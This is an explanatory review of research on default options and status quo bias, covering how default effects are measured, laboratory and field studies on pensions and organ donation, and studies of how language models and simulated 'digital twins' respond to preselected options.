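# Default options and why harmful or low-value settings stay in place

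## What a default is and how its effect is measured

A default is the option that takes effect if a person makes no choice. A new phone comes with a ringtone, a browser and a search engine already set. A new employee who never fills in the pension form is either enrolled in the company's pension plan or left out, depending on which default the employer chose. Many people keep the default even when changing it is easy and another option would suit them better. Researchers in economics, psychology and law have tried to work out how many people do this, why, and what they lose by it.

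Pension enrollment is the usual example of a default. Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement savings plan that takes contributions out of an employee's pay. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues compare three ways of enrolling people in one. Under *opt-in*, a new employee stays out of the plan until she asks to join. Under *opt-out*, she is in the plan until she asks to leave. Under *active choice*, there is no default, and she must choose whether to join before a deadline.

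Software can use the same three designs. In *Why Not Privacy by Default?*, Willis discusses proposals to let people control online tracking through a default of either "Track-Me" or "Don't-Track-Me". A "Track-Me" default makes tracking opt-out, so a firm may record what a user does until the user turns tracking off, while a "Don't-Track-Me" default makes it opt-in. An active-choice version would show a set-up screen with two empty boxes and require the user to tick one before continuing.

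Setting a default is one part of *choice architecture*, the way a designer arranges and presents options, which also includes the order of a list and the wording of a button. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in their book *Nudge*. Goldstein, Johnson and colleagues (2008) repeat its central observation that choice architecture is unavoidable, because a list, for example, must have some order. A *nudge* is a change in choice architecture meant to steer people without removing options or changing prices much, so a heavy tax on one option is not a nudge. In *Which Way To Nudge?*, Goldin (2015) counts a default as a nudge only if the burden of leaving it is small compared with what is at stake.

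*Deceptive design*, also known as a dark pattern, is an interface that misleads or pressures people into choices they would not otherwise make. A default such as a pre-ticked box is a nudge if its label is plain and the user can untick it on the spot, but it becomes deceptive if the designer words the label so that unticking seems to switch the feature on.

A default also differs from a setting that a person once picked. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, define the status quo alternative as "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision", which takes in both. Suppose one person uses the browser that came with her laptop, and another uses a browser he installed six years ago after trying several. Both are staying put. His staying is at least weak evidence about his tastes, since the browser suited him once; hers may reflect only a contract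 between two companies. *Status quo bias*, the tendency to keep the present or previous option more often than preferences alone would explain, can affect both of them. (An update that resets his browser would put him in her position.)

### The default effect, with a worked example

The *default effect* is the share of people who end up with an option when it is the default, minus the share who end up with it when it is not. To measure one, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, asked Americans online to imagine moving to a new state and stating on a registration form whether they wished to be organ donors. When "Yes" was already selected, 73.5 percent ended up as donors, compared with 62.5 percent when "No" was already selected, a default effect of 11 percentage points. A third group saw neither answer selected, and 69.7 percent said yes.

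Suppose a company tests two default settings for sharing diagnostic data (such as crash records) on separate but similar groups of 1,000 app users. In the group where sharing is on by default, 900 users share their data, compared with 200 in the group where it is off by default. The default effect is 90 percent minus 20 percent, or 70 percentage points.

Suppose nobody rejects a default just because it is the default. The 200 people who share when sharing is off by default turned it on themselves, so they would also share if it were already on. The 100 who refuse when sharing is on by default would also refuse if it were off. The other 700 follow the default, whichever it is. The company can count these followers but can't identify them, because it sees each user under only one default.

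The two rates alone don't show what the 700 want. At least 200 of the 1,000 users want to share, since 200 turn sharing on when it is off by default, and at most 900 do, since 100 turn it off when it is on by default. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) proves more generally that, under assumptions like these, the share of people who prefer an option lies between the two observed rates. With a 70-point default effect, that range is very wide.

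A third measurement can narrow down how many of the 700 followers want to share. Suppose the company gives another 1,000 similar users an active choice, and 400 share. If those answers show what people want, then 200 of the followers want to share and 500 do not.

| Group | Users | Sharing on by default | Sharing off by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share either way | 200 | Share, as they wish | Share, as they wish |
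| Refuse either way | 100 | Refuse, as they wish | Refuse, as they wish |
| Follow the default, want to share | 200 | Share, as they wish | Misplaced |
| Follow the default, do not want to share | 500 | Misplaced | Do not share, as they wish |

The "on" default misplaces 500 people and the "off" default misplaces 200. By a simple headcount, "off" is better.

### What the calculation assumes

This result depends almost entirely on the figure of 400, the number of people who shared under active choice. If *w* users want to share, the "on" default misplaces 900 − *w* people and the "off" default misplaces *w* − 200, so the two are equal when *w* is 550. Had 700 people shared under active choice, the result would have been reversed, with "on" misplacing 200 and "off" 500. It therefore matters a great deal whether active choices show what people want.

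The wording of a question can affect people's answers even when no option is preselected. Chandrashekar and colleagues asked participants whether they would like to hear about further health surveys. Among those who saw no answer already selected, 93.4 percent agreed to contact when the line read "Notify me about more health surveys", but only 25.3 percent did when it read "Do NOT notify me". About three quarters of the second group therefore clicked "Yes" to a sentence refusing contact. In a similar question about organ-donation information, with results combined across all the default settings, 24.9 percent consented under the positive wording and 64.6 percent under the negative. Most people seem to have clicked "Yes" to the health surveys and "No" to the organ-donation material however the line read, perhaps because many of them missed the word "NOT".

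Removing the default entirely is also hard. The employer that Carroll and colleagues studied told new staff to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join the 401(k). About 5 percent never returned it, and the firm treated them as having declined, so the active choice still had an unadvertised default of not enrolling. A set-up screen that asks for a choice has the same problem, because the app must do something when a user closes the window without choosing. Goldin adds that one option may feel like the status quo even when nobody has marked it as the default. Joining the new plan can feel like continuing as before to an employee who had a 401(k) in her last job, but like a change to a colleague who never had one. An outsider may find this influence harder to detect than that of an official default, where the favored option is known.

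Active choices deserve more trust when people have time, understand the options and see the costs and benefits of each with equal prominence. Goldin suggests that a large employer could give a random sample of its staff a financial counsellor, then use their choices to set the default for everyone else. Sparing most people the work of deciding also matters in software, where a program may have hundreds of minor settings and few users would want to decide on each.

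Comparing groups with different defaults isolates the default's effect only if the groups are otherwise alike. Random assignment makes them alike, but groups in natural comparisons often differ. In New Jersey, the default car insurance policy restricted the right to sue, and drivers could pay more for the full right. In Pennsylvania, the default policy included the full right, and drivers could give it up for a lower premium. Chandrashekar and colleagues recount that 20 percent of New Jersey's insurance customers bought the full right, while 75 percent of Pennsylvania's kept it. The default probably explains much of that 55-point gap, but drivers in the two states may also have differed in income or in what insurers charged them.

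Defiance would also change the count. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 app users always do the opposite of the default. The same totals of 900 and 200 then come from 150 people who always share, 50 who never do, 750 who follow the default and 50 who defy it. The default effect is still 70 points, because it equals the percentage of followers minus the percentage of defiers. The figures of 500 and 200 misplaced users become minimums, because a defier who wants to share but switches sharing off is also misplaced.

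Some people make the same mistake under both settings. A user who wrongly believes that diagnostic data includes her photographs will refuse to share it under either default, and the calculation will count her refusal as a firm preference. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method corrects only errors that the default causes. The method also assumes that the default doesn't change what people want.

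Finally, a headcount gives every misplaced person equal weight. If each of the 200 people who miss out under "off" lost more than two and a half times as much as each of the 500 exposed under "on", the "on" default would do less harm in total. The headcount also leaves out the *switching cost*, the time, effort or money needed to leave a default, which falls on 100 people when sharing is on by default and on 200 when it is off. Effects on other people are missing too. Crash reports from some users may help the company fix faults for all users, and Goldin notes that where a choice has large effects on others, the best default may depend on more than the choosers' preferences.

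### Why a low opt-out rate does not show approval

In the invented example, 10 percent of the 1,000 users turn sharing off when it is on by default. Of the 900 who leave it on, 500 do not want to share, but a product manager could easily report that 90 percent of users are content with it.

Sunstein and Thaler once proposed choosing the default that the fewest people leave, because a low opt-out rate suggests satisfaction. Goldin objects that the rate misses followers, who by definition keep whichever default is set and so are affected by the choice. Apart from defiers, people who opt out have a preference strong enough to survive either setting, so the default hardly affects where they end up. Defiers leave either default, so they add the same number to both opt-out counts and don't change which one is lower. In the app example, the rule picks "on", which 100 people leave, over "off", which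 200 people leave, even though "on" misplaces 500 users and "off" misplaces 200.

Even if most people choose the same option under both defaults, that option may not be the better default. Goldin imagines a sandwich shop that gives each customer an apple or an orange. When apples are nearer the till, 80 percent of customers take an apple, and when oranges are nearer, 60 percent still do. The 60 percent would take apples either way, so the placement affects only the 20 percent who switch, and all of them might prefer an orange.

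Estimates of what followers want depend on why they are assumed to follow the default. Goldin and Reck used records from an American firm where 49.1 percent of new employees joined the pension plan under opt-in and 85.9 percent under opt-out. By the logic of the app example, 63.2 percent of employees would have made the same choice either way, and 77.7 percent of that group wanted to be in the plan. If followers want the same as other employees of their age, sex, race and pay, about 71 percent of them preferred to enrol. If people instead leave a default only when they have enough to gain to justify the effort, the same enrolment rates give an estimate of 56 percent.

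People may keep a default for at least four reasons, any of which can produce the same opt-out rate. They may like the setting. They may dislike it, but not enough to go to the trouble of switching. They may take it as an *implied recommendation*, trusting that whoever set it thinks it suitable. Or they may never have noticed it. *Inattention* here means not considering the choice at all, so even a large gain from switching has no effect. A single opt-out rate can't separate these causes, but experiments partly can, for example by making the switch easier for some users and pointing out the setting to others.

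A low opt-out rate does not necessarily mean that people are satisfied with a default. When the iPhone launched, AT&T, its American carrier, made printed, itemised bills the default. Goldstein and colleagues report that a month later, some customers received bills of up to 300 pages, listing thousands of data transmissions even though their plan was unlimited. They complained, and AT&T soon made a brief summary the default. Opt-out counts from the first few weeks could have suggested that customers were happy with itemised billing, when many had probably never thought about it.

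### Low-value settings, harmful settings and who gains

The itemised bill was a *low-value setting*, one that the user would change if informed, attentive and able to switch without effort or expense. A *harmful setting* leaves the user or other people worse off than an available alternative. Many settings are both, but a setting that uploads the user's address book to an app can be harmful without being low-value. A fully informed user may keep it because it helps her find friends on the service, while the people in her address book lose some privacy without having a say.

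The test for a low-value setting, which asks what a fully informed user would choose, does not always give a clear answer. Willis observes that most consumers oppose tracking but also want many of the benefits it can bring. Their answer may depend on whether the question makes them think of the tracking or the benefits. For these users, being "misplaced" is a matter of degree, so an exact count of misplaced users would be more precise than the test allows.

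Whether people stay with a default, whether they are worse off for staying, and who gains from it are separate questions. The default effect helps answer the first. The second needs evidence about what people want or what happens to them afterwards, and the third needs evidence about the company and anyone else the setting affects. AT&T's customers stayed for at least a month, and some were worse off, but the company hardly gained because it had to print and mail the bills. Goldstein and colleagues think this expense helped end the practice. They also report that changing a default brought another company $40 million a year for a small fixed programming cost. That company would have had a strong financial reason to keep the new default even if customers had disliked it.

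## Questionnaire and laboratory experiments: why people keep a default

Samuelson and Zeckhauser ran the first controlled tests of status quo bias. Their subjects were 486 students at Boston University and Harvard, more than three quarters of them in the first year of an MBA. The students spent 20 to 25 minutes in class filling in a questionnaire and were not paid.

Each question described a decision and listed two, three or four options. In the neutral version, all the options were new. In the status quo versions, one of them was already in place, and the student could keep it or change. No student saw two versions of the same question, so the comparison is between different groups of students.

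### The inheritance question

In the neutral version of one question, the student has inherited a large sum from a great-uncle and must choose among four investments. Shares in a moderate-risk company have a 50 percent chance of gaining 30 percent in a year and a 30 percent chance of losing 20 percent. Shares in a high-risk company may double or may lose 40 percent. Treasury bills return a nearly certain 9 percent, and municipal bonds return 6 percent free of tax. In the status quo versions, the great-uncle has left a portfolio instead of cash, a large part of which is invested in one of the four. The student is told that the taxes and commissions on any change would be insignificant.

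| Investment | Chose it when it was already in the portfolio | Chose it in the neutral version | Chose it when another investment was in the portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk shares | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk shares | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

Students chose each of the four investments more often when the great-uncle had left it to them than when it was one of the alternatives. But the groups were small (only 19 students inherited the municipal bonds), and only the 26-point gap for those bonds was clearly larger than chance would produce. When the list had three options instead of four, students chose the moderate-risk shares slightly less often as the inherited holding (38 percent) than as an alternative (44 percent).

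The case for a bias therefore rests on the whole questionnaire, which also covered job offers, car colours, a safety budget and other matters. For 46 of 66 options, people chose the option most often when it was the status quo, less often in the neutral version, and least often when it was an alternative to the status quo. This count includes each option once for every list length in which it appeared. By chance alone, about one option in six would show that order.

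Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the answers with a straight line. If *N* is the share of students who pick an option in the neutral version, the share who pick it as the status quo is about 0.177 + 0.83*N*, and the share who pick it when something else is the status quo is about 0.83*N*. The gap between the last two, about 18 percentage points, is the default effect. It is the same for any option, popular or not, and for any number of options. Unpopular options gain most in proportion. An option that 10 percent of students pick in the neutral version gets 26 percent as the status quo, while one that 60 percent pick gets about two thirds.

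Samuelson and Zeckhauser illustrated the size of the effect with an election. If two candidates would split the vote evenly when neither held office, an incumbent would get 59 percent and the challenger 41 percent. With four candidates who would each get 25 percent if none held office, the incumbent would get 38.5 percent and each challenger 20.5 percent. They called this a metaphor and did not claim to explain real elections, where incumbents also have records, money and name recognition.

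Two further questions measured the strength of this pull. In one, students acted as a water commissioner dividing a short supply between a town and its farmers. They gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the previous commissioner had given it 100,000 in an earlier drought, and 200,000 when the previous figure was 300,000. They moved well away from the old figure, but it still influenced their choice, a pattern called *anchoring*. In the other, students ran a consulting firm whose next landlord would pay all its moving costs. Those in an old building would give up about 10 percent of the new building's rent to move there, but those already in the new building wanted 22 percent off before they would move to the old one. Without a bias toward the current building, the two figures should have been about equal.

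When the experimenters explained the pattern afterwards, most students readily believed it of the group but doubted that they themselves had shown it.

### Harvard health plans and a teachers' pension

Samuelson and Zeckhauser then looked for the same bias in real choices. In 1986, Harvard had 9,185 employees in eight health plans, and only about 3 percent switched in a typical year. Because people who stay may simply like their plans, they compared long-standing employees with new ones of the same age, who had to choose a plan. Blue Cross/Blue Shield had been the dominant plan in 1980. Among employees aged 21 to 31, it covered 6.4 percent of newcomers and 27.4 percent of those who had enrolled before 1980. Among those aged 52 to 61, the figures were 24.7 and 50.0 percent. Existing members would have had to switch about ten times as often to match the newcomers' distribution across plans.

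Some of that gap may reflect good reasons for staying. Blue Cross let members choose their own physician, and someone who has seen the same doctor for fifteen years has more to lose by leaving than a newcomer who has no doctor yet. When a cheaper version of Blue Cross with the same freedom of choice appeared in 1985, 466 members moved to it in the first year. These employees did respond to a better offer, at least when it was easy to compare with their current plan and let them keep their doctor.

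The other field check gives weaker evidence of bias. TIAA-CREF ran pensions for some 850,000 participants, mostly university staff, who divided their contributions between a bond fund and a share fund. They could change the split every year at no cost, yet only 28 percent had ever done so. However, new participants chose much the same splits as old ones, so the old ones could have been content with theirs. Samuelson and Zeckhauser acknowledge that the comparison can reveal a bias only if newcomers' choices change over time, and here they had barely changed. In a survey, though, only one in three participants called their original split an informed choice, and one in four called it a guess. Many were evidently keeping a split that they had never really worked out.

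In both cases people stayed with something they had once picked, like the man in the previous section who installed his own browser. The questionnaire comes closer to a true default, because the great-uncle made the choice.

### Repeating the questionnaire

The first preregistered repeat, in which researchers commit to their methods before collecting data, was published more than thirty years later. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) put four of the original questions to 311 and then 316 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks. They found strong support for the bias in the questions about the safety budget, the inheritance and a choice of university jobs, but no substantial support in the question about the colour of a car.

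The car question had already produced mixed results among the 1988 students. With four colours on offer, 15 percent chose red when it was an alternative and 53 percent when it was the status quo. But with two or three colours, the students showed little consistent bias. People may know what colour of car they like, in which case a status quo would influence them less.

### Organ donation and consent to further contact

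Countries that treat everyone as an organ donor unless they object have much higher consent rates than countries where people must sign up, as McKenzie (2021) notes, but countries differ in many other ways. In 2003, the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein avoided this problem by using the online question about moving to a new state that Chandrashekar and colleagues later repeated. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) reports that 42 percent agreed to donate under opt-in, 82 percent under opt-out and 79 percent under active choice.

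The default effect is 40 points, and almost all of it comes from the opt-in side. If the active choices show what people wanted, the opt-out default gave about 3 people in 100 the wrong donor status, and the opt-in default gave about 37 the wrong one. This asymmetry made the experiment popular with advocates of opt-out donation. In the repeat, the asymmetry went in the same direction, but the default effect was only 11 points. The opt-out default gave about 4 people in 100 the wrong status, and the opt-in default about 7.

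In 2002, Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse studied a choice closer to a software setting, which was whether participants in an online health survey would agree to hear about more surveys. They reported that the default and the wording each affected consent. The replication confirmed only the effect of the wording. Chandrashekar (2020), reporting on both replications with 1,920 participants in all, found that the results for the consent question "fail to support predictions based on default effects". FORRT's *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the 2023 paper on this replication as a failure and a 2022 version as mixed.

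The failed repeat is a problem for anyone who cites the 2002 experiment as evidence about privacy settings, but it doesn't show that defaults have no effect on them. Many participants in the repeat apparently missed the "NOT" in "Do NOT notify me" and so misread the question, which makes their answers a poor measure of the default's effect.

### Effort

The most obvious reason to keep a default is that changing it takes effort. Leaving a pension plan may require a form, a phone call and a password, and a person who would gain ten dollars by leaving may reasonably decide to stay.

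The 1988 questionnaire largely rules out the effort or expense of switching as the cause. Ticking one box takes as much work as ticking another, and the questions either excluded any other effort or expense or gave no reason to expect it. The bias still appeared, so effort and expense can add to a default effect but aren't necessary for one.

Thinking also takes effort, so someone who finds it tiring to compare four investments might keep the one already in the portfolio. Van Gestel and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 2020 by giving participants an extra mental burden while they chose. If people keep defaults to avoid thinking, the burden should have made them keep the default more often. According to White and colleagues, it did not affect how often they kept it.

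Samuelson and Zeckhauser offer another reason why the effort of thinking through a choice may matter outside the laboratory. A person who no longer remembers why she chose her health plan can reasonably presume that she had good grounds, and save herself the work of deciding again. They concede that some of their students may have thought similarly about the safety budget. The question gave the students almost no information, and whoever set the existing budget presumably had a reason.

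### Implied recommendation

In experiments published in 2006, Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein tested whether people treat a default as information about what the person who set it thinks they should do. They first asked participants to imagine being the policymaker who must choose the rule for organ donation. Participants who favoured donation were more likely to choose opt-out. The researchers then studied people who face a default. Participants who learned that a policymaker had chosen opt-out tended to infer that the policymaker thought people ought to donate.

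So the inference is often correct, and someone who knows little about the matter and trusts whoever set the default can sensibly follow it. This reason for keeping a default differs from effort because making it easier to switch would not remove the message.

If people read a default as advice, it should have less effect, or even the opposite effect, when they distrust the adviser. Some evidence supports this. Brown and Krishna (2004) studied consumers choosing features for products such as computers and keyboards, and White and colleagues report that the default effect reversed when the consumers were sceptical. A shopper who suspects that the seller has preselected the most profitable option has a reason to pick something else. Reiter and colleagues (2012) found an even sharper reversal in an experiment with parents on the vaccine against human papillomavirus. When the default was no vaccination,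 75 percent accepted the vaccine for their sons, but only 52 percent did when the default was vaccination. Distrust is one possible explanation, though the two percentages alone can't establish it. Whatever the cause, these parents look like the defiers described in the previous section, and there were enough of them to make the default effect negative.

### Loss aversion, the order of reasons and plain inertia

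*Loss aversion* is a tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Suppose one phone has a better camera and another has a longer battery life. A person who starts with the first phone sees switching as losing camera quality and gaining battery life. If the loss weighs more, she keeps the first phone. If she had started with the second, she would have kept it for the same reason.

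Dinner and colleagues (2011), in *Partitioning Defaults*, proposed that such a pattern arises because people first consider reasons for the default, which makes it harder to think of reasons for the alternative. In their experiments, people chose between two kinds of light bulb, one of which was the default, and wrote down what came to mind. They tended to list reasons for the default earlier, and to list more of them. These lists alone could not show that the reasons affected the choice, because people might have listed them to justify a choice they had already made. But the default effect weakened when the experimenters had people think about the alternative first, which suggests that the order of thoughts partly causes the effect.

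Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, argues that loss aversion isn't needed to explain why people keep what they have. In his account, people act only when they have a motive to, so a person who sees no advantage in switching will stay where she is. Preferences are also usually vague. Someone might have no clear preference between a mug and any sum from roughly 3 to 7 dollars. If she has the mug, she won't sell it for 5 dollars, and if she has 5 dollars, she won't spend it on the mug. She seems to overvalue whatever she owns, even though losses matter no more to her than gains.

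Gal designed a question to separate loss aversion from inertia. He asked 110 undergraduates to imagine owning a quarter minted in Denver or Philadelphia, and to say whether they would swap it for one minted in the other city if doing so took almost no time or effort. Over 85 percent said they would keep their coin. Inertia predicts this result, but loss aversion doesn't, because exchanging a quarter for an equivalent one involves no loss in the ordinary sense.

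The experiment shows that people can stay put without loss aversion, but loss aversion may still contribute when the options differ, as the two phones do. Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought that it contributed to the bias, but they noted that a bias had also appeared in questions with no obvious gains or losses, including those about the safety budget and the car colours. Replication has since confirmed the budget result but not the colour result.

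How much people lose by keeping a default depends on which account is right. Nobody is worse off for keeping a Denver quarter. If inertia operates only where people have no clear preference, most of those who keep a default give up little in their own judgment, although a range as wide as 3 to 7 dollars could still allow real losses over many decisions. Loss aversion could stop people from making even a change they would be glad of a week later.

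Samuelson and Zeckhauser also suggest regret as an explanation. People tend to feel worse about a bad outcome if they caused it by acting than if it followed from doing nothing, so a student who sells the great-uncle's shares risks more self-reproach than one who keeps them. The two also list a wish to justify earlier decisions. This could explain why people keep a plan they once picked, but it does little to explain why they keep a factory setting, which they never picked.

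### Inattention and short decision time

All these explanations assume that the person considers the choice at all. The economists Andrew Caplin and Daniel Martin tested this assumption in a laboratory experiment, using the time people took as a sign of how much attention they paid. They found that when the options were complicated and the default was probably decent, some people accepted it without examining anything, which Caplin and Martin called dropping out. Improving a default may therefore stop some people from studying the options and finding something better.

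White and colleagues studied decision time. In their first experiment, 122 people on Mechanical Turk earned a ten-cent bonus. Some then learned that it would go to a children's cancer charity unless they clicked on a smiley face, and others that they would keep it unless they clicked. The money was real, which is unusual in this literature. The researchers recorded how long each person took to decide, but people who decide quickly may differ from slow ones in other ways, such as education. So in three later experiments the researchers controlled the time, giving some participants as little as two seconds.

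Short time limits made the donation default considerably more effective, while with longer limits its advantage was small or absent. The last experiment, preregistered and run on a nationally representative sample, separated the actual time limit from people's belief that there was one. The effect appeared even when participants didn't know their time was limited, so a feeling of pressure can't be the whole explanation. Two seconds may simply be too short for some people to weigh the alternative or even click on it, so the default takes effect when the time runs out.

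Two earlier experiments had found that time made no difference. In the light-bulb study, quick deciders took about 20 seconds and slow ones about a minute, and the default worked equally well on both. In a study of hotel amenities by Steffel and colleagues, both groups took around five minutes, whether or not the experimenters had asked them to take at least one minute. White and colleagues reply that neither study included truly fast decisions. That is fair, but the light-bulb default still worked on people who took about a minute. Time pressure seems to strengthen some defaults without being necessary for all of them. A person who dismisses a consent banner to reach a web page is in something like the two-second condition, while a new employee with a month to return a pension form is not.

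### The organ-donor question, put to people and to simulated people

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested whether software can stand in for human subjects. They built "digital twins" of real people by giving a language model, GPT-4.1, each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions and instructing it to answer new ones as that person would. In one of their 19 studies, 600 people and their twins answered the organ-donor question in its 2003 wording and chose between a cheap electricity supplier and a green one. Each twin had the same defaults as its human counterpart.

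The green-energy default had a large effect on the people but no clear effect on the twins, while the organ-donor default had a large effect on the twins but no detectable effect on the people.

| Who answered the organ-donor question | Donors under opt-in | Donors under active choice | Donors under opt-out | Default effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) | 42% | 79% | 82% | 40 points |
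| People, Chandrashekar and colleagues | 62.5% | 69.7% | 73.5% | 11 points |
| People, Peng and colleagues | about 57% | not tested | 61% | about 4 points |
| Digital twins, Peng and colleagues | about 54% | not tested | 88% | about 34 points |

(The approximate figures follow from the overall donor rates of 59 percent for people and 71 percent for twins, on the assumption that the two groups were equal in size.)

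The twins' answers were much closer to the result published in 2003 than to the answers of the people they were supposed to imitate. Peng and colleagues think the model's training data contained many descriptions of that famous experiment, whereas they had changed the company names in the energy question. The twins also predicted individuals poorly. On the organ-donor question, a twin gave the same answer as its human counterpart 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Testing a default on simulated users therefore risks reproducing textbook findings about defaults instead of showing how real users would respond.

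The effect on people in the table has shrunk each time. With about 300 people per group, the 2025 figure has a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way, so it is consistent with the 11 points found in the replication but not with the original 40. Americans may have firmer views on donation than they did in 2003, or regular survey-takers may have seen the question before. The same 600 people responded strongly to the energy default, so they did not ignore defaults in general.

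### Language models as the ones who choose

Language models also fill in forms and choose options for people in interfaces where something is already selected. Peng and colleagues' twins imitated particular people, but other experimenters have tested how models respond to a default when they aren't imitating a specific person.

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) compares several models with human participants on the same choice tasks. Making an option the default increased how often most of the models chose it by more than it did for people. This was true of GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, among others, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were only slightly more responsive than people. In one analysis, Gemini 1.5 Pro did the opposite and always declined the default. When the nudge was a suggested alternative instead of a default, people followed it much less if it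 was a poor option, but the models stayed highly responsive. These models are now old, so the results can't be applied directly to current ones.

In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) tested seven newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.4, in two games. In one, four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource, which yields less per token as the group takes more. In the other, each player contributes up to 30 tokens, and the group gets a benefit only if the total reaches 60. The researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to each possible answer, first with no default and then with a number already filled in. The default's pull on that number is its second probability minus its first, a measure closely related to the default effect.

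The pull was large on average and depended heavily on how one sentence in the prompt was worded. In the shared-resource game, it averaged 53 percentage points when the model was told that the value was preselected and could be changed. It fell to 42 points when the model was invited to "select whatever number you prefer", and rose to 70 when it was told that the system "suggests" the value. In the contribution game, the pull was 41 points with the first wording. The invitation reduced it to 15, and the "suggests" wording also reduced it, to 32.

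One default was 26 tokens, which the researchers chose because no strategy for the game leads to it. GPT-5.4 gave it a probability of 27 percent under the first wording and 88 percent when the researchers told the model that the value "has been pre-filled" and that it could keep that value or choose another. The two wordings mean practically the same thing to a human reader.

Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that the wording matters more than the choice of model, but their figures support only a weaker claim. At 26 tokens, GPT-5.1 gave the default a probability of at least 92 percent under all four wordings, while Llama 3.3 never went above 1 percent. For those two models, the choice of model mattered more than the wording. The experiment also switched off the step-by-step reasoning that some of the models can do before answering, and it left out Claude and Gemini, which do not expose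 the necessary probabilities. The results can't show whether a model treats the number as an instruction, anchors on it or repeats a pattern from its training data. Similar numbers are therefore not enough to show that the human explanations of effort, trust and regret apply to models.

### What a few minutes of hypothetical choice leave out

Almost all the choices in these experiments were hypothetical. No student received the great-uncle's shares, and no one joined a donor register. This could exaggerate default effects, because people with nothing at stake have little motive to switch, which by Gal's reasoning is when they keep the status quo. Higher stakes should make people examine the alternatives more carefully.

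Samuelson and Zeckhauser argue that laboratory experiments understate the bias. Their students had not lived with the status quo for years, told colleagues about it or built habits around it. More importantly, the questionnaire listed every alternative, whereas in ordinary life people may not realise they have a choice. A question about privacy settings, for example, alerts the reader to a choice that a phone owner who never opens the menu may miss. Presenting the choice to everyone therefore removes much of the inattention that an experiment might otherwise have measured, and researchers cannot recover it by adjusting the percentages.

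Both arguments are plausible but support opposite conclusions, so a default effect of 11 or 40 points in a questionnaire poorly predicts the effect in a real pension plan or app. The experiments are better evidence of which causes can operate than of how much each contributes outside the laboratory.

Questionnaires also give little evidence about how long a default's effect lasts, because they end before it could fade. Montero-Porras and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people played the shared-resource game for several rounds. The default changed how much people took at first, but its influence faded over later rounds once the experimenters had removed it. Employees enrolled in a pension plan by default also have time to change their behavior, since they can leave the plan in any later month.

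## Records and field trials on pensions, organ donation and electricity

Employers, health services and power companies have changed defaults and recorded what people did afterwards, in some cases for years. Researchers can use these records to check whether people who accept a default end up better or worse off, which no questionnaire can show. In most cases, changing the default had a large effect on enrolment but a much smaller one on the final outcome, such as money saved or organs transplanted.

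### One company's switch to automatic enrolment

In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that switched its 401(k) from opt-in to opt-out. The new default applied only to people who joined after the switch, so Madrian and Shea could compare them with people who had joined shortly before. Among employees with 3 to 15 months at the company, 37 percent were in the plan under opt-in and 86 percent under opt-out, a default effect of 49 percentage points. These figures come from *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a review that Madrian co-wrote.

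Under the new system, an employee who did nothing contributed 3 percent of her pay to a money market fund, which is very safe but earns little. Madrian and Shea found that nearly two thirds of automatically enrolled employees were still contributing at that rate to that fund. Few earlier employees had chosen this combination. The default therefore got some people to save who would otherwise have saved nothing, but it probably also led others to contribute at a lower rate than they would have chosen.

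Another employer's records suggest roughly how many people a low default holds back. The employer first enrolled new staff at 3 percent of pay and later at 6 percent. It also paid a *matching contribution*, money an employer adds in proportion to what the employee puts in, and 6 percent was the lowest rate that earned the full match. After 15 to 24 months under the 3 percent default, 28 percent of employees were contributing 3 percent and 24 percent were contributing 6 percent. Under the 6 percent default, the figures were 4 percent and 49 percent. About a quarter of the staff thus saved half as much under the lower default and gave up some of their employer's money. Nearly everyone joined the plan under either default, so the lower one had no compensating advantage.

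People leave a default pension contribution rate if it is high enough. In *Automatic Enrollment with a 12 Percent Default Contribution Rate* (2023), only 25 percent of employees were still at the unusually high default after a year.

The effect on participation also shrinks over time, because employees under opt-in gradually sign up. Beshears and colleagues found that automatic enrolment at other large companies raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points six months after hiring, but by only 31 to 34 points after three years.

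### From enrolment to money saved

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, measured how much of this effect remains as retirement savings. They used nine natural experiments, which are changes that firms made for their own reasons but that happened to create comparable groups. Four American firms introduced automatic enrolment alone. Two that already had it added *auto-escalation*, which raises an employee's contribution by 1 percent of pay each year unless she opts out. Three introduced both at once. In all nine, the change applied only to new staff, so Choi and colleagues compared 62,430 people hired in the year after it with 55,937 hired in the year before, and followed both groups for up to five years.

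Most earlier studies had looked at the contributions of employees who were still at the firm. Choi and colleagues instead calculated what each employee had left on leaving. They assumed a steady investment return of 5 percent a year, so that the stock market's ups and downs would not affect the comparison. If *b* is the balance as a fraction of yearly salary, it grows each month according to

*b*(*t*) = 1.05^(1/12) × *b*(*t* − 1) + *c*(*t*) × (1 + *mv*) / 12

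where *c* is the employee's contribution rate, *m* is the employer's match, and *v* is the part of the match that has *vested*, which means that the employee keeps it when she leaves. They then subtracted withdrawals and worked out what constant contribution rate, with no match and no withdrawals, would have produced the same final balance.

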